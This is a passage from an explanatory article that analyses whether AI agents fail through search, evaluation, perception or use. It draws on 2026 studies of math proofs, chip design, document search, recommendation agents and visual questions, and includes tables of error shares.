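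Abouzaid and colleagues found that a program that calls a model many times can produce better mathematics than the model alone, but at a much higher price. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems, while ProofCouncil, which used mainly the same model, cost $3,186 for nine. Such programs can generate more attempts and check them more carefully, so an improvement doesn't show whether the model alone had lacked enough attempts or careful enough checking.

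Expert refereeing doesn't scale the way Lean does. Thirty people can read 39 proofs, but they couldn't select the best of 10,000, and they have to start again for each new system.

### When checking is slow or partial

*GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty among engineers who use AI to design computer systems. The survey covers more than 275 papers, on subjects from writing software to laying out chips. It finds that in all these areas models generate designs ever faster while the evaluator remains slow, expensive, noisy or incomplete, a problem it calls the "feedback loop crisis". To score a single processor design, for instance, a team may have to simulate every clock cycle or measure real hardware.

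A slow evaluator can cause a search failure. Suppose a model proposes 10,000 designs in an hour, and simulating one design takes an hour. After a week, a team with one simulator has scored 168 of them. The best design is probably among the 9,832 that nobody scored, so it never entered the considered set. This is a search loss by the loss formula, but a faster simulator would help, as would a better proposer.

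Teams often use a fast substitute instead, which can turn the search failure into an evaluation failure. When engineers place the parts of a chip, they commonly estimate wiring length from the smallest rectangle around each group of parts that must be connected. This estimate tends to be lower for good layouts, but it leaves out congestion, signal timing and the power supply. A layout that squeezes hundreds of wires through one narrow gap can get an excellent score and be impossible to build. The more layouts a program tries, the more likely it is to find one like that.

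For software, the usual evaluator is a test suite. Tschand and colleagues point out that large projects also have unwritten conventions, which small programming benchmarks leave out. If a change passes every test but copies a function the project already has, a benchmark that counts passing tests would record a success, even though a maintainer could reasonably refuse the change.

A team could find out which failure causes such refusals by having maintainers review several passing attempts at each task. If the maintainers accept some attempts and refuse others, the tests can't separate good code from bad, and a better evaluator would help. If they refuse every attempt, the model may not be producing any acceptable code.

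The survey is good evidence that slow and partial checking is a widespread complaint. But it compares papers with different goals and methods, so it can't show how much any one system would gain from a perfect evaluator.

### Finding the page and reading it

Researchers can count search and evaluation failures separately in document search, because an agent has to find the right page before it can answer from it. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested agents on questions about 800 PDF files. The agents searched by keyword, looked at images of the pages, and could search again if they hadn't found the answer. The study classified 3,273 errors by agents built on more than a dozen models.

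| Error | Share |
|---|---|
| Retrieval: wrong document | 35.7% |
| Comprehension: right page, wrong answer | 28.8% |
| Navigation: right document, wrong page | 23.0% |
| Refusal: no answer | 12.6% |

Retrieval and navigation errors, which are both failures to find the page, make up 58.7% of all errors. But weak models account for far more of the total than strong ones. GPT-4.1 Nano answered 19.5% of questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 82.2%, so GPT-4.1 Nano made about four and a half times as many errors. It probably also accounts for around half of all refusals.

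The strongest agents fail more often at understanding documents than at retrieving them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went to the wrong document for 4.0% of questions and misunderstood the right page for 8.6%. The study suggests that retrieval is largely solved for the best systems, but they may still have trouble with search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about another 7% of questions wrong through navigation errors and refusals. If most of those were navigation errors, it failed to find the right page about as often as it misunderstood the page.

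The same study also calls retrieval the main bottleneck, which seems to contradict this. That claim rests on a component replacement test with people, who answered 82.2% of questions correctly using the agents' search tool and 99.4% when given the right pages. Search clearly limited the people, but the test doesn't show how much models would gain from having the right pages, since a model might still misunderstand them.

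The experiment with people also shows why the error count may underestimate search failures: an error that looks like bad reading may go away when the search is fixed. On questions that only Gemini 3 Pro got right, 64% of the people's errors were comprehension errors, yet almost all errors of this kind disappeared when people received the right pages. Perhaps searching had tired or distracted them, and they read more carefully when they didn't have to search.

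### Choosing from a given list

The results of *PMRecBench* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) suggest the opposite. The study tested agents that recommend clothes and films. For example, a user might show a picture and ask for a shirt with the same pattern. The agent ranks 30 candidates using the request and the user's past ratings. Five candidates fit the user's taste but not the request. Another five fit the request, but the user disliked them or had never tried them. One target fits both the request and the user's taste.

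Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 find the first decisive error in each of 125 cases where an agent failed to rank the target first.

| First decisive error | Share |
|---|---|
| Misread the request | 20.8% |
| Understood the request, but ranked by the request alone | 58.4% |
| Used both the request and the user's tastes, but still ranked wrongly | 17.6% |

Most of these failures occurred in ranking. But the target was always among the 30 candidates, so the agents couldn't have failed to find it. The study therefore can't show whether search or evaluation limits a recommendation agent that must search a whole shop. Its sample is also small, with 25 failures for each of five models. If 15 of one model's 25 failures are of one kind, the true share could be anywhere from about 39% to 79%.

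Another experiment in the study is stronger evidence because it changes what the agents see. When four agents received only the user's ratings and predictions based on them, they were good at ranking the target above items the user disliked or hadn't tried. Adding the request made them worse at this by 4.6 percentage points for clothes and 4.2 for films. The agents could use the ratings but gave them less weight once they also had a picture to match.

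In some cases an agent noticed that its ranking conflicted with the user's tastes but left the ranking unchanged. This might be a use failure, or the agent might have decided that the picture mattered more. There may also be a search failure inside the evaluation, since the agents rarely looked up the clothes the user had rated before.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pictures with a plain description of what the user wanted, the loss was no longer statistically significant. Part of the problem therefore came from interpreting the pictures.

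### Misreading the input

An agent that misperceives its situation may fail even if it searches and evaluates well. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

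The usual tests can misclassify such errors. Suppose a picture shows six keys on a ring, but a model detects only five because two overlap. If it answers "five" in every attempt, the error counts as a search failure under pass@k, because the right answer never appears. If someone suggests "six" and the model scores it lower than "five", the error counts as an evaluation failure under Ng's comparison. But neither a wider search nor better reasoning about the answers would help much if the model keeps detecting only five keys.

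Extra attempts helped little on this exam. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 93.4% of questions correctly with one attempt, and a perfect selector choosing among four attempts would have reached 95.3%. More reasoning also helped little with pictures. Kelly and colleagues sorted the questions into groups of four similar ones and measured how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. The table shows the effect of more reasoning on Gemini 4 Carbon.

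| Questions | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

An engineer who suspects a perception failure can describe the picture accurately in words and ask the model again. If the model now answers correctly, it had probably misread the picture. Replacing the pictures with text in the recommendation study was a test of this kind.

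The exam also produced some of the clearest recent examples of use failures. In 132 cases, a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these, it worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. Small, fast models made 111 of the 132 mistakes.

The 73% figure doesn't describe AI failures in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, and 58% of the final questions include a picture. An AI judge assigned the causes after reading one wrong answer for each model and question. A second AI judge agreed on 84% of the causes and put the share of perception errors at 72%.

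### Does the limit shift as models improve?

When a proposer improves, evaluation failures can become more common even if the evaluator stays the same. Suppose an agent finds the right page for 50% of its questions and answers correctly from 80% of those pages. It therefore finds the right page but answers wrongly on 10% of all questions. If a better search finds the right page for 90% of questions and the agent still answers correctly from 80% of those pages, these failures rise to 18% of all questions.

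| Right page found | Correct answers | Search failures | Evaluation failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 72% | 10% | 18% |

Evaluation failures rise from a sixth to nearly two thirds of all failures because the agent has more chances to misunderstand a page. This may explain much of the difference between weak and strong models in the document study. It also means a diagnosis of one model may not hold for the next.

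In mathematics with an exact checker, search is still the limit, but systems are improving quickly. Epoch AI (2026), which runs the Erdős benchmark, now lists 17 of the benchmark's problems as solved, though people may have solved some of them. In First Proof, the best system got six or seven problems right in June and nine in October. The two batches had different problems, so better systems may not explain all of the increase.

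Perception is improving too. On Kelly and colleagues' reliability measure for the vision questions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 62.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%.

A stronger model didn't solve the problem for recommendations. Three commercial models understood requests about as well as the open model Gemma-4-31B or better, but they followed users' tastes less well. All three were fast, inexpensive versions, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

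The table below compares the evidence by task. Researchers changed part of the system or its input and measured the effect in only three of these studies (on websites, robot planning and recommendations), and never with one of today's strongest models. The error counts for document search, recommendations and simple questions show what went wrong, but not how much fixing the errors would help. The best evidence on the newest models comes from mathematics, where Lean rules out selection errors.

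| Task | Test | Models | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conjectures in Lean | Exact checker, repeated attempts | GPT-6 Astra and four others | Proofs are hard to find | About three attempts on most conjectures |
| Research proofs in words | Expert referees | Nine entries in two batches, 2026 | 23 of at most 45 submissions correct in October | Doesn't separate missing proofs from misjudged ones |
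| Chip design and large software projects | Survey of published work | Many | Checking is slow or partial | Doesn't measure the gain from better checking |
| Short programs | Best possible use of model-written tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Missing programs dominate on one benchmark, selection on another | One small model from 2024 |
| Operating websites | Stronger proposer or selector | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 72B, GPT-4.1 | A stronger proposer helped most | No perfect selector, and an error count from one task |
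| Robot planning | Perfect predictions, better first proposals | Small planners in simulation | Search limits block pushing, less clear for crossing rooms | The cost function may have removed good plans |
| Grading proofs | Expert labels for each step | 29 models, 2025 | Weaker models missed nearly all mistakes | Doesn't separate overlooked flaws from misjudged ones |
| Document search | Error count | More than a dozen, mostly from 2025 | Search errors lead overall, comprehension matters more in strong models | Weak models dominate the count |
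| Recommendations | Error count, changed inputs | Five small or mid-sized models | Most failures come in ranking | The target is always on the list, and only 25 failures per model |
| Simple questions with pictures or text | Error count by an AI judge | 18 models, including the newest | 73% of wrong answers are perception errors | Researchers chose questions that models had failed |
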